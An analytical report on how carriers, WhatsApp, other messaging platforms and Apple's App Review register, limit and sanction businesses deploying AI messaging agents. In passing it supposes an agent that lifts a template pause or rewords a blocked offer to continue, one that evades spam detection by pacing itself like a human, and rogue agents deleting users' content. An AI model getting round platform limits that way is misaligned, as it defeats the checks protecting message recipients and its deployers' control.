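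The clinic could owe $3,000 if it sends its texts through Sinch and someone hijacks its agent to send a single phishing text to a T-Mobile user. That is more than 16 times the $181 it paid for its first year of registration. Lizama says the fines apply per message, so ten such texts could bring $20,000 in T-Mobile charges alone. The clinic's contract with the agent's vendor would determine whether it could recover any of this money.

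These sums could easily hurt a small clinic, but they do little to deter a fraudster who registered with a stolen identity and doesn't intend to pay. T-Mobile's fines don't apply to personal users. PolitiFact checked social media posts that said they did and rated the claim false. The bride therefore faces no fine under this schedule, whatever her agent sends from her phone.

### What the FCC makes carriers block

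Carriers have done most of the blocking so far by choice. Leggin says they blocked more than 55 billion spam and scam texts in 2024. The FCC requires much less. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists two blocking duties for texts.

The first duty covers numbers from which no genuine text should come. These are invalid, unassigned and unused numbers, and numbers whose owners have asked carriers to block texts that appear to come from them. The duty took effect on 3 September 2024, according to the FCC's *Effective Date for Text Blocking Rule Provisions Set for September 3, 2024* (2024). It applies to ordinary SMS and picture messages, but not to iMessage, WhatsApp or RCS, the newer standard for texting between phones.

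The FCC's *Targeting and Eliminating Unlawful Text Messages* (2024) introduced the second duty. If the FCC's Enforcement Bureau notifies a carrier that a particular number has sent illegal texts, the carrier must block everything from that number and certify that it has done so. The Bureau must explain which law the texts broke, so the rule is better suited to a number with a known record of abuse than to an agent that has just started misbehaving.

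Neither duty would normally affect a registered agent that texts from its own valid number. Stopping such an agent quickly is up to the carrier or provider, and US law leaves carriers largely free to decide. However, the FCC requires a contact point for senders who can document that a carrier has blocked their texts by mistake.

The FCC puts more conditions on discretionary blocking of calls than of texts. A carrier that blocks a pattern of calls without letting its customers opt out must reasonably conclude that the calls are highly likely to be illegal. It must also have human oversight and stop blocking once it knows that the calls are probably lawful. The FCC sets no comparable test for texts. Leggin credits this "light-touch" approach with letting carriers act quickly against spam. It also makes it easier for carriers to block an honest agent's texts than its calls.

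### How voice calls differ

Federal law applies more clearly when the clinic's agent phones patients than when it texts them. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Such calls therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent, whatever equipment dials the number. The same agent could text people from a waiting list without meeting the Supreme Court's definition of an autodialer, so it might avoid the consent rule for automated texts.

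Since 2015 the FCC has let people withdraw consent in any reasonable way, which would presumably include telling an AI caller not to ring again. FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for the Commission's September meeting, would instead let callers name one exclusive method. That would suit older systems that only accept key presses, but it seems hard to justify for an agent that can follow a conversation.

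Calls also have an authentication system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's provider attaches a digital signature to the caller's number, and the recipient's provider checks it. This makes numbers harder to fake, but doesn't show whether the caller is honest. The FCC decided in 2023 not to require authentication for texts. Leggin explains that texting already needs a valid originating number, so fake numbers have been less of a problem than people using real numbers to pose as a bank.

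The nearest equivalent to The Campaign Registry is the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, which lists phone companies instead of callers. Each company must file a plan for preventing illegal calls, and other phone companies may accept calls directly from it only if its filing is in the database. Kelley Drye notes that companies must now recertify their filings by 1 March each year. The FCC can impose daily fines for false or outdated entries.

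Even so, unreliable companies get into the database. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a July proposal, aims to keep them out, find those already listed and stop removed companies from returning. It would also require more information from each company. The database had over 11,000 filings at the time of the proposal, five years after it opened.

### Does registration reduce abuse?

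Singapore has the most encouraging figures. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority reported that scams by text fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. In March 2022 the government opened a registry of the names that businesses display instead of a phone number, such as the name of a bank. It made registration compulsory on 31 January 2023, and phones now label texts from unregistered names "Likely-SCAM".

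That fall came before registration was compulsory, and the starting point was unusually bad. In December 2021, a wave of texts impersonating OCBC, a large bank, had cost about 790 customers S$13.7 million. Banks then stopped putting clickable links in texts, which may explain some of the improvement. The total number of scams recorded by police rose from 23,933 in 2021 to 31,728 in 2022 and 46,563 in 2023. The registry may well have made it harder to impersonate a bank by text while scammers moved to messaging apps and social media, though scams on those channels might have grown anyway.

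India goes further than the US by requiring businesses to register message templates, with gaps for details such as a name or amount. Carriers block texts that don't match. This would restrain an AI agent far more than the US sample messages do, because the agent couldn't freely compose a reply. But when carriers began enforcing the check in March 2021, many one-time passwords and bank messages failed to arrive, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India suspended enforcement for a week.

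The Indian regulator counted 189,419 complaints about unregistered telemarketers in August 2024 and 151,497 in October, a fall of 20%. The figures cover calls as well as texts, and the regulator had told carriers in August to disconnect these telemarketers, so the fall is better evidence that disconnection reduces complaints than that templates do. The August figure also shows that a lot of unwanted traffic was still avoiding the registration system several years after it began.

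In the United States, complaints about texts have fallen while losses from scam texts have risen. Leggin reports that text complaints to the FCC and FTC fell by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2023, as carriers were introducing 10DLC. The FCC cites consumer losses from scam texts of $86 million in 2020 and $231 million in the first nine months of 2022. The FTC's figure for 2024 was $470 million.

One explanation is that registration and filtering removed a lot of crude spam but fewer of the scams that take large sums. People might also have stopped reporting texts that cost them nothing. Both series depend on what victims choose to report, and there is no comparable group of Americans whose carriers didn't adopt registration. The figures also end before the carriers began blocking all unregistered business texts in February 2025, so they don't measure the effect of full enforcement.

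The volume of spam is equally hard to measure. In its December 2023 order on unlawful texts, the FCC used an estimate of 225.7 billion spam texts a year and valued the nuisance of each at five cents, which suggests that the estimate counts delivered texts. If so, the 55 billion that carriers blocked in 2024 would be about a fifth of all attempted spam texts. But the two figures come from different sources and years, and the carriers' trade association has an interest in a high count of blocked texts.

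Some fraudulent texts bypass registration. The FCC found that a significant share came from email addresses, through gateways that turn emails into texts and let the sender stay anonymous. Tracing the senders is slow. Leggin says that CTIA's programme for investigating suspicious texts had traced over 172,000 by June 2025 and made more than a dozen referrals to law enforcement.

The links in these texts are difficult to block. In October 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, linked more than 194,000 web domains to one campaign of fake toll and delivery notices since January 2024. Most of the domains were active for less than a week, which leaves little time for someone to report a link and for a carrier to investigate it. These domain counts don't measure how many texts got through or how many people lost money.

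Similar groups also use iMessage and RCS, which are covered by neither 10DLC registration nor the FCC's requirement that carriers block texts from invalid numbers. Stricter rules for ordinary texts could therefore reduce fraud on that channel while increasing it on others. The national figures don't track individual senders across channels, so it isn't possible to tell how much fraud was prevented by registration and how much just moved.

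## Rules for automated accounts on messaging platforms

Fraudsters who switch from ordinary texts to WhatsApp face different rules. Meta writes these rules, runs the network and can close the account at either end of a conversation, which gives it options that US carriers don't have. It can approve the wording of a business's first message, and it can deliver part of a mailing and hold back the rest until it sees how people react.

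### Getting an agent onto WhatsApp

Suppose the clinic wants its agent to use WhatsApp as well as texts. It creates a WhatsApp business account inside a business portfolio, Meta's name for the record that groups a company's accounts and phone numbers. It then connects the agent's harness to the business API.

Meta offers to verify the business by checking its legal details, but the clinic can start without this. Under Meta's *Messaging Limits* (2026), a new portfolio may write first to 250 people in any 24 hours. The clinic can raise this limit to 2,000 by getting verified, or by delivering messages to 2,000 different people within 30 days using well-rated templates, which takes eight days at 250 a day. In either case, Meta checks message quality before raising the limit. An impostor who behaves well for eight days could therefore reach the same limit as a verified clinic, whereas US carriers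 block all business texts from unregistered numbers.

Some deployers can't join WhatsApp at all. Its Business Messaging Policy (WhatsApp, 2026) excludes police forces, armies, and political parties, candidates and campaigns, although AT&T gives political campaigns its fastest texting rate. The policy also prohibits using WhatsApp for debt collection, which could be a problem for an agent that chases overdue invoices, and sending health information where the law requires a more secure system. The clinic should therefore check health privacy law before its agent discusses a patient's blood test.

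WhatsApp's consent rule is looser than the carriers'. A business needs a person's number or username and their agreement to receive messages. According to Meta's *Get opt-in for WhatsApp* (2025), this agreement must name the business but needn't mention WhatsApp. CTIA, the carriers' trade association, wants a separate opt-in for each campaign. The clinic's existing sign-up form would probably meet WhatsApp's rule.

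### Templates and the 24-hour window

To start a conversation, the clinic's agent has to fill in the gaps in a template that Meta has approved in advance. Meta's *Template review* (2026) promises a decision within 24 hours, after automated and manual checks, while the review of a 10DLC campaign can take weeks.

The clinic must supply sample values for the gaps. Meta rejects a template that begins or ends with a gap, or has too many gaps for its length. These formatting rules also stop a deployer from getting a nearly blank template approved and letting a language model write the rest. Meta uses machine learning to check the text that fills the gaps. Other reasons for rejection include asking for a full card number, threatening legal action and duplicating an existing template.

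India's carriers check templates in a similar way, but WhatsApp makes an exception. When a patient messages or calls the clinic, a 24-hour "customer service window" opens, during which the agent can write to her without a template. Each further message from her restarts the 24 hours.

This makes the rules stricter when an agent starts a conversation than when it replies. If a patient responds to an approved reminder by asking whether to fast before her blood test, no template check would catch a wrong answer from the agent. If the patient's own agent replies for her, each of its messages would restart the time limit on replies, so the two agents could keep messaging each other indefinitely.

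Replies used to be free of charge. Under Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), since 1 October 2026 each business number has had 1,000 free replies a month and paid for the rest. The clinic's agent, at 900 messages a day, would use up its free replies on the second day. If the clinic had no payment method on file, Meta would then stop delivering the agent's replies, which would unintentionally limit a runaway agent. If the clinic did have one, the charges would be only a weak limit. At 0.68 cents per reply, the rate Meta uses in a worked example for Brazil, 100,000 pointless replies would cost $680.

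### How the sending limit grows

Above 2,000, the limit rises automatically to 10,000, then 100,000, and then disappears. Meta moves a business up one level within six hours if its messages are high quality and it used at least half its current limit in the past week. A clinic that writes to 300 patients a day needs the 2,000 level and will stay there because it never uses half of that limit.

WhatsApp bases its limits less on a company's background than US carriers do, and more on how recipients respond. A stolen tax number therefore helps a fraudster less, but a patient one can still get a high limit by sending harmless messages first.

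The limit is on how many different people a business contacts outside an open window. Replies don't count towards it, so it wouldn't restrain an agent that gives bad answers to everyone who writes in.

Since October 2025, all the phone numbers in a portfolio have shared one limit instead of each having its own, so a business gains nothing by spreading its traffic across several numbers. But one busy agent can now use up the limit for all the others. If the clinic's marketing agent messages 2,000 people in the morning, the appointment agent can't send reminders that afternoon.

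### When recipients start blocking the agent

Meta rates WhatsApp message templates and phone numbers separately. According to Meta's *Template quality rating* (2026), a template is rated green, yellow or red based on negative feedback and how many people read it. A phone number's rating is based on the past seven days, with recent days counting for more. Webex Connect's *WhatsApp Business Phone Number Quality Rating* lists blocks, reports and the reasons people give for blocking among the signals used for this rating. Meta doesn't publish how many blocks it takes to change a rating's colour.

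The table shows what could plausibly happen to a dental chain with a limit of 10,000 and two phone numbers. The chain uses one number to send reminders. An agent uses the other to offer teeth whitening to 6,000 patients, many of whom don't want it. The ratings are illustrative, but the pauses and the limit follow Meta's rules.

| What happens | The offer's template | The number's rating | The chain's limit |
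| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent starts sending | Unrated; Meta holds some messages back | Green | 10,000 |
| Few patients react at first | Meta releases the held messages | Green | 10,000 |
| Patients block and report the number | Yellow, then red; paused for 3 hours | Yellow | 10,000 |
| The agent resumes and more patients block it | Red again; paused for 6 hours | Red | 10,000 |
| The template turns red a third time | Disabled | Red | 10,000 |

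The chain's messaging limit stays at 10,000 despite its low rating, but the chain loses its chance of moving up to 100,000. Before 7 October 2025, a number whose rating stayed low for seven days dropped a level, which would have cut the chain's limit to 1,000. Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits* (2026) records the end of that rule. AWS still describes the old rule in its WhatsApp guide, so a deployer who relies on a provider's documentation may expect a reduction that no longer happens.

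Under its policy, WhatsApp can still limit a business's messages based on user feedback. In its opt-in guidance, Meta also warns of rate limits for businesses whose quality stays low. Neither document specifies what reduction a given rating would trigger.

Meta's *Template pausing* (2026) describes these pauses. Each one stops a single template, and the agent can go on using others from the same number, although Meta warns that repeated low ratings may eventually affect the number too. Meta also lets a business unpause a template through the API, and its *Template fundamentals* (2026) allows an account to create up to 100 new templates an hour. An agent that treats the pause as an obstacle to its task might lift it, or submit the same offer in different words. The chain should not give the agent access to template management.

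Holding messages back can prevent more harm than pausing a template afterwards. Meta's *Template pacing* (2026) describes how Meta does this for new marketing templates and others without a green rating. It delivers messages up to an undisclosed threshold, then waits for feedback. If the feedback is good, Meta sends the rest, and if it is bad, Meta drops them. If there is no clear signal in time, Meta sends the held messages anyway, because it aims to deliver even delayed mailings within an hour in nearly all cases. An hour may be too short to collect useful feedback if the agent sends its offer while most patients are at work. Reminders and other informational templates are exempt unless the business has recently had one paused.

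A stronger version covers the whole portfolio. Under Meta's *Business portfolio pacing* (2025), Meta releases a large mailing in batches and checks the feedback on each batch before releasing the next. If the feedback suggests suspicious activity, Meta drops the remaining messages and stops the business from sending or creating any templates during a review. In the example, this would halt the whitening offer on the first day, but also the appointment reminders.

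Meta began gradually introducing portfolio pacing in December 2025. It applies to businesses that have sent fewer than 500,000 template messages in the past year and to those Meta is already watching. Established high-volume senders are otherwise exempt, so a faulty agent can do the most damage when it belongs to a trusted company, as with the carriers' scores.

### From a warning to a permanent ban

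Low ratings are a separate matter from breaking the rules. For businesses that repeatedly violate its policies, for example by sending spam or selling prohibited goods, Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform policy and spam enforcement* (2025) sets out these steps:

1. **Warning.** Meta tells the business which policy it violated.
2. **Template block.** The business can't send templates or add phone numbers for one or three days.
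3. **Full block.** It can't send any messages or add numbers for 5, 7 or 30 days.
4. **Account lock.** It can't send anything until it wins an appeal.
5. **Permanent removal.** It loses access to the business platform.

A new number immediately shares the portfolio's full limit, so without the ban on adding numbers, a blocked agent could switch to a new number and continue at the same volume.

The second step, a template block, does not restrict replies. An agent that misleads patients who write to the clinic could therefore keep doing so, and only the third step would stop it. In severe cases, such as scams, child exploitation and the sale of illegal drugs, Meta skips the early steps and removes the business immediately.

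Meta usually follows these steps but doesn't guarantee them. Its terms for WhatsApp Business let it suspend access immediately for any breach, or end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason (Meta, 2025). After terminating an account for a violation, WhatsApp may ban the whole organisation from its products. As with the carriers' suspensions, the vendor's agent could keep serving other clinics.

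### Telegram, Discord, Slack and RCS

Other platforms put their checks in different places. The table gives the main rules for four of them as of 2025. A "server" on Discord is a community with its own channels, and a Slack "workspace" usually belongs to one employer.

| | Proof of identity | Who may start a conversation | Rate limit | Review | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telegram bot | A Telegram account, which needs a phone number | The user | About 30 messages a second in total and one a second in a single chat; more for a fee | None before launch | Telegram removes the bot |
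| Discord bot | A Discord account; an identity check to go beyond 100 servers | The bot, once a server's manager has added it | 50 requests a second | For growth beyond 100 servers, including access to message text | The server's manager removes the bot; Discord disables it |
| Slack app | A Slack account | The app, once someone has installed it in the workspace | About one message a second per channel | By Slack for its Marketplace; by the employer if it chooses | The employer removes the app; Slack cuts off its access |
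| RCS business sender | The company's legal identity | The business, with consent | Varies by carrier | Before launch, by Google or the carrier | Google or the carrier suspends the sender |

Telegram asks for almost no proof of who runs a bot, but a bot can't write to someone who hasn't contacted it first. A clinic could therefore answer patients through a Telegram bot but couldn't send reminders to those who had never opened it. A fraudster's bot faces the same restriction, so it needs an advertisement, a link or another account to bring victims in.

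Discord and Slack largely let whoever runs a server or workspace decide which automated accounts to allow. An office manager who installs a scheduling agent in Slack knows what it is for, can see what it writes in shared channels and can remove it quickly. She is closer than the carriers are to Kraakman's "chaperone", a gatekeeper who monitors an ongoing relationship and can stop misconduct. This oversight depends on her paying attention and does little about private messages she can't see.

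RCS verifies the company sending the message and shows the recipient its name and logo instead of an unfamiliar number. This makes it harder to impersonate a bank, but it also makes mistaken advice from a verified clinic more believable.

Apple Messages for Business combines several of these approaches. Apple approves the company, and the customer normally starts the conversation.

### What the terms say about AI

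WhatsApp allows automated replies but requires "prompt, clear, and direct escalation paths". These can be a transfer to a person within the chat, a phone number, an email address, website support, a visit to a branch or a support form. A clinic's agent could meet the rule by giving an email address, even if nobody reads the inbox over the weekend. Apple is stricter and expects a business to have staff who can take over the conversation. Telegram and Discord have no general handover rule for bots, whose operators may be hobbyists with no staff.

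WhatsApp's policy also doesn't require an agent to disclose that it is AI. It prohibits misleading customers about the nature of a business or its activity, which might cover an agent that claims to be a human receptionist, but it doesn't address that case. Telegram and Discord label bot accounts in the app, so users can see that they are dealing with software even if the bot claims to be human. The label doesn't distinguish a language model from a simple script.

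Several platforms restrict the use of messages to train AI. Republic World's *No More ChatGPT on WhatsApp* (2025) reported that WhatsApp's revised business terms prohibit AI developers from using its business tools to train their models. The same terms exclude general-purpose AI assistants, but Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) makes an exception where the law requires Meta to admit them. Discord and Telegram also prohibit developers from training models on platform data, and Slack added a similar rule to its API terms in May 2025.

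A platform can see what data leaves through its API, but not what a developer later does with it. Slack partly addressed this in 2025 by limiting new commercial apps outside its Marketplace to one request a minute for message history, with at most 15 messages per request. Such an app can still collect up to 21,600 messages a day, but copying a large company's archive would take a long time.

Two of WhatsApp's older data rules may matter more to an ordinary deployer. A business may not share information from one customer's chat with another customer, and it may not ask for full card or identity numbers. A clinic's agent that uses one memory for all patients could break the first rule by accident. The clinic can prevent this by having the harness give each conversation a separate memory.

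### What WhatsApp can see despite encryption

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the two ends of a conversation hold the keys to read it. In a chat between two friends, the ends are their phones, but when a business uses Cloud API, Meta's hosted version of the business API, one end is a Meta server. Meta's *Data Privacy & Security* (2026) explains that Cloud API decrypts a customer's message, forwards it to the business, and encrypts the reply. Cloud API keeps messages for up to 30 days.

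Meta's servers therefore handle the clinic's conversations in readable form. But Meta promises to use the messages only on the business's behalf and on its instructions, unless directed otherwise. Its documents describe automated checks of templates and the text filled into them, but no such checks of free-form replies. So the agent's bad advice about fasting would get through mainly because Meta has promised to act as the clinic's service provider and would need medical knowledge to spot the mistake, rather than because of encryption.

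WhatsApp, which carries encrypted messages, looks for unusual sending patterns and collects spam reports. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) described detection at three points: when an account registers, while it sends messages and after users report it. The Next Web's *WhatsApp will sue businesses for abusing bulk messaging* (2019) mentions profile photos as another source of unencrypted information. For example, a spammer might use the same photo on many accounts.

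Platforms can identify crude abuse from an account's activity alone. NDTV Gadgets 360 (2019) reported WhatsApp's example of an account that registers and, five minutes later, tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds. That is 400 a minute, far above CTIA's range for a typical consumer. At the time, more than 75% of the accounts that WhatsApp banned for bulk or automated behaviour had no recent reports from users. An AI agent could avoid this signal by waiting a week after registering and then writing at a human pace. WhatsApp would then have to rely more on complaints from recipients.

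When a user reports a WhatsApp message, reviewers see that message, the four before it and metadata about the users, according to SlashGear's *WhatsApp privacy promise might not be as strong as it sounds*. Five messages are usually enough to recognise an advertisement for fake pills. They are much less useful for identifying a scammer who has spent 200 messages befriending someone, because the request for money may look like one friend asking another for help. Translation errors have also led reviewers to flag companies as weapons dealers for selling razors.

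Telegram's bot chats and the text channels on Discord and Slack don't have end-to-end encryption, so these companies could search whole conversations for slow scams, which WhatsApp can't do in chats between personal accounts. The companies would still have to read large numbers of private messages and judge which were dishonest.

### What the ban figures show

The best regular figures on WhatsApp bans come from India, where rules introduced in 2021 require large platforms to publish monthly compliance reports. Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies* (2026) gives the latest total of 5,470,958 Indian accounts banned in April 2026, or about 182,000 a day. There is no comparable worldwide series. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* noted that Meta published regular enforcement reports for Facebook and Instagram but not for WhatsApp.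 Meta does announce individual campaigns, such as the removal of nearly 7 million accounts reported in The Signal's *Meta bans nearly 7 million WhatsApp accounts* (2025).

The Indian totals rose steeply before they fell. Commsrisk (2025) counted 28 million bans in 2022, 76 million in 2023 and 21% more in 2024. Monthly bans peaked at a record 9,967,000 in January 2025. The April 2026 figure is 45% lower, but it isn't clear why. There may have been fewer abusive accounts, WhatsApp may have stopped more of them at registration, or the remaining ones may have become harder to detect.

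WhatsApp's published ban totals show that it can remove accounts on a scale that would be impossible if people had to examine each one, but they are less informative about AI agents. According to Editorji's *WhatsApp says it banned over 2.2 million Indian accounts in September* (2021), more than 95% of bans that year were for unauthorised automated or bulk messaging. That category would include an AI agent, but also a simple script that sends the same advertisement to thousands of people. The totals don't separate the two or show how many of the accounts used the business API.

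Ban totals don't show how long each account operated before the ban or whether its owner came back with another number. A fraudster who loses ten accounts in a month adds ten to the total, even if he keeps committing fraud. A hundred accounts that WhatsApp closes before they send anything count for more than one account that it closes after a year of fraud.

WhatsApp may now rely more on user complaints to decide which accounts to ban. The Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp Bans Over 98 Lakh Accounts In India In June* reported that WhatsApp banned more than 9.8 million accounts in June 2025, about a fifth of them (1.98 million) before any user complained. In 2019, three-quarters of banned accounts had no recent user reports. The two figures cover different places and may define a complaint differently, so they are only weak evidence of a change. If WhatsApp does rely more on complaints, agents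 that deceive people without annoying them are more likely to avoid bans.

Reports of some accounts can lead a platform to others that nobody has reported. The Bridge Chronicle's *Over 9,400 WhatsApp Accounts Banned in India in 2026* (2026) described a case that reached an Indian court that year, in which an initial list of about 3,800 scam accounts led WhatsApp to a network of more than 9,400 in total. The same method could help when one operator runs the same agent on many accounts, provided that someone reports a few of them.

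The totals also include mistaken bans. In August 2026 WhatsApp locked a number of users out for 24 hours without warning. The Hitavada's *Several WhatsApp users say accounts ‘put under review’* (2026) quotes a WhatsApp spokesperson as saying "sometimes we get this wrong". WhatsApp didn't say how often, so a rise in bans could reflect better detection or more mistakes.

A phone number is also a poor guide to who is using an account. Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (November 2026) reported that Meta had closed the 176,000 accounts at the request of Pakistan's telecoms regulator, in response to fraud from deactivated or recycled numbers. The person who originally registered such a number may have had nothing to do with the messages later sent from it.

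## App review rules that bear on AI agents

If the clinic puts its agent in an iPhone app where patients can book appointments and ask questions, it needs an Apple developer account, and Apple reviews the app before patients can download it. Carriers and messaging platforms check a sender's details and sample messages, but Apple's reviewers can try the agent itself. However, the agent's model runs on a server that Apple doesn't control.

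### From developer account to update

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* take the clinic through these stages:

1. **Identity.** The clinic must give truthful, up-to-date information about itself. In healthcare and other highly regulated fields, the app should come from the legal entity that provides the service, not from an individual developer.
2. **Submission.** The clinic submits a finished app with a working demo account, and keeps its server running during the review. It must describe new features specifically, because Apple rejects generic descriptions.
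3. **Checks.** Apple scans the app for malware, and says that experts review every app.
4. **Approval.** The app can take up to 24 hours to appear in every country's store. If Apple rejects it, the clinic can reply to the reviewers or appeal.
5. **Updates.** Each new version goes back to Apple with a description of what has changed.

Apple may review app updates less strictly than new apps. According to iDrop News' *Apple’s New App Store Rules Aim to Stamp Out Copycat Apps*, developers of copycat apps often avoid the full review for new submissions by changing an existing listing to resemble a popular app. Apple also promises not to delay bug fixes to live apps over guideline violations, unless the violations raise legal or safety issues.

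Apple rejects apps made with a commercial template or app generation service unless the business that provides the content submits them itself, so a vendor whose agent works for 200 clinics can't submit an app for each one. Each clinic can submit its own app, or the vendor can offer a single app in which patients choose their clinic. With a single app, Apple could stop new downloads for all 200 clinics at once, while carriers would have to act against each clinic separately because they see 200 separate brands. But Apple's rule on who should submit healthcare apps may favour separate apps.

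Many rejections have little to do with how an app behaves. Caddora's *17 App Store and Google Play rejections in three months* (2026) logs the experience of a developer who builds apps with AI coding tools. The App Store rejected this developer's apps 13 times between August and November 2026, seven of them over the names, words or pictures in the store listing. One developer's log is weak evidence, but the pattern resembles 10DLC registration, where most rejections concern paperwork.

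Under its app review rules, Apple may look more closely at medical apps that could give inaccurate information, and it expects them to remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions. A reviewer might therefore ask the clinic's agent whether to fast before a blood test, but can try only a small sample of questions. If the agent gave a harmful answer to one question in 500, a reviewer who asked 20 questions would have about a 4% chance of seeing one. At 900 answers a day, the agent would give the clinic's patients almost two harmful ones.

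### What can change after approval

Approval covers only the app that Apple examined. The clinic can change the agent's instructions or model on its server an hour later.

| Change after approval | Does the installed app change? | Position under Apple's rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinic redesigns a screen built into the app | Yes | The clinic must submit a new version |
| The clinic rewrites the agent's instructions | No | Probably allowed if the agent's functions stay the same |
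| The clinic switches to another company's model | No | The clinic must disclose where personal data goes and get permission |
| The clinic lets the agent take payments | No | The clinic must describe the new function and let reviewers test it |
| The app downloads code that adds a feature | Yes | Apple prohibits this |

Three of the changes don't alter the installed app, so Apple may not learn of them unless the clinic reports them or a user complains.

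Some developers exploit this. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of which posed as everyday services such as language tuition. When someone downloaded one of the apps, it sent details such as the user's location and language to its server, which then selected either an innocent version or one that generated sexual images from uploaded photos. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms seemed to be one trigger for the explicit version, so a reviewer who opened the app directly would probably have seen the innocent one.

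In October 2026 Apple added a separate rule against this tactic, guideline 2.5.19. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as restating an existing ban on apps that behave one way during review and another way afterwards. A developer who breaks the rule can lose the app and the developer account. Tsai argues that App Review cannot prevent this kind of deception, only punish it later. That seems right for any behavior controlled from a server. The threat of losing an account should still deter a clinic with a reputation to protect, but probably not a network that sometimes published dozens of apps a week.

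The rule is also poorly suited to honest mistakes. If the supplier updates the model and the clinic's agent starts giving worse advice, the app has no hidden feature and the clinic has misled nobody. The clinic may not know about the update.

### Code, chatbots and personal data

Under Apple's Guideline 2.5.2, an app must be self-contained and may not read or write data outside its designated area of the phone. It also may not download or run code that adds or changes features in itself or another app. Apple makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, if users can see and edit all the code.

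This rule would stop an agent from rewriting its own app after review, but not from acting through a server. For example, an assistant connected to a user's email account could delete every message without any new code reaching the phone.

Guideline 4.7 allows some software that isn't part of the app Apple reviewed. The list includes chatbots, plug-ins, and small apps and games written in web languages. The developer is responsible for all of it and must:

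- filter objectionable material, let users report it and block abusive users;
- get the user's consent each time before sharing data or permissions with an individual piece of software;
- get Apple's permission before giving the software access to the phone's built-in functions;
- provide an index of all the software on offer;
- identify software that exceeds the app's age rating and restrict access by age.

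The index is a problem for agents that write software on request, because developers can't list that software in advance. For example, a bride might ask her assistant for a calculator to split the cost of hotel rooms. Apple's guidelines don't make clear whether the calculator would be a permitted mini app under 4.7 or prohibited new code under 2.5.2.

Apple's guideline 5.1.2(i) requires developers to disclose clearly that an app will share personal data with third-party AI, and to get explicit permission first. Apple added the explicit mention of third-party AI in November 2025, according to 9to5Mac. QAwerk's *Apple App Store AI Data Sharing Guidelines* suggests that many teams have added a chatbot or summariser to a live app without updating their privacy declarations.

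If the clinic's agent uses an outside company's model, the app must ask patients for permission before sending their questions to that company. A reviewer can check that the app asks, but not where the clinic's server later sends the data. Asking for permission also does not make the agent's answers more accurate.

Another part of the same guideline would restrict the bride's assistant more than the carriers' rules do. An app may contact people from a user's address book only at the user's explicit initiative and "on an individualized basis". It can't offer a "Select All" button, and it must tell the user how the message will appear before sending it. So if the assistant is an iPhone app that gets guests' details from her contacts, telling it to "Sort out the hotel rooms" probably isn't enough to let it message all 150 guests. She would apparently have to choose each one herself.

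Apple also requires apps that use another company's service to have permission under that service's terms, and can ask for proof. An agent that books flights through an airline's website could break this rule even if the passenger requested the booking.

### The June 2026 changes

Apple revised its guidelines on 8 June 2026, but a ConductAtlas (2026) comparison of the old and new texts shows no change to 2.5.2, 4.7 or 5.1.2(i). The October revision did not change them either.

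The June changes dealt mainly with harmful content and low-quality apps. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* reports that guideline 1.2 now makes developers responsible for removing user-generated content that breaks Apple's rules or their own. If Apple finds such content, it asks the developer to remove it and submit an improvement plan. Apple may take the app down until the developer shows improvement, and can remove the app immediately in serious or repeated cases. Rijo reports that since October the guideline has explicitly covered "AI content creation apps". It isn't clear whether that includes an agent that only answers patients' questions.

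Apple also tightened its spam rule, 4.3(b). Apple now tells developers not to submit apps that are indistinguishable from what is already widely available, and says it may remove apps in crowded categories if they don't improve or attract customers. AI coding tools make such apps much quicker to produce. In a smaller change, Apple banned spam, phishing and unsolicited messages in Live Activities, which show updates on the phone's lock screen.

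### The dispute over AI coding apps

The hardest test of these rules so far has come from apps for "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an AI model writes it. Users want to try the result on their phones, but that means running code that Apple hasn't reviewed.

One of these apps, Anything, launched on the iPhone in November 2025. According to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store*, co-founder Dhruv Amin says people have used it to publish thousands of apps in the App Store. Apple began blocking updates to Anything in December. In March 2026 it emerged that Apple was also blocking updates to two similar apps, Replit and Vibecode. Replit's mid-May update was its first in four months, according to Hall (2026) in *iPhone vibe coding app ships first update in four months*, so its trouble had apparently begun by January.

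Amin tried to satisfy Apple with a version that showed previews in a web browser instead of inside the Anything app. Apple blocked that version too, and on 26 March it removed the app from the store for violating guideline 2.5.2. Apple told MacRumors that it had no specific rule against vibe coding and that these apps had to follow its longstanding guidelines. Anything was back in the store by 3 April.

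On 15 May, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had "worked things out with Apple" and released an update that lets users run several coding agents in parallel. AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) notes that neither company explained whether Replit had changed its previews. Vibecode was still blocked in April, according to Gadget Hacks, which also said that Apple had published no guidance specific to app builders.

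According to Gadget Hacks, Apple tends to accept apps that create software if that software then runs in a browser. Building apps this way is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee approval. Apple removed the app Anything after its developer had proposed doing this.

Also in May, The Information reported that Apple was working on a way to allow apps with AI agents while keeping its security and privacy standards. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* adds that Apple wanted to prevent problems such as rogue agents deleting users' content. The report gave no details of how the system would work.

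### Security or business?

The security argument is that review offers little protection if an app can later run any code a model writes. A developer could get a harmless app builder approved and then use it to deliver a fake banking screen. AppleInsider similarly argues that Apple designed its review for apps that stay the same after approval.

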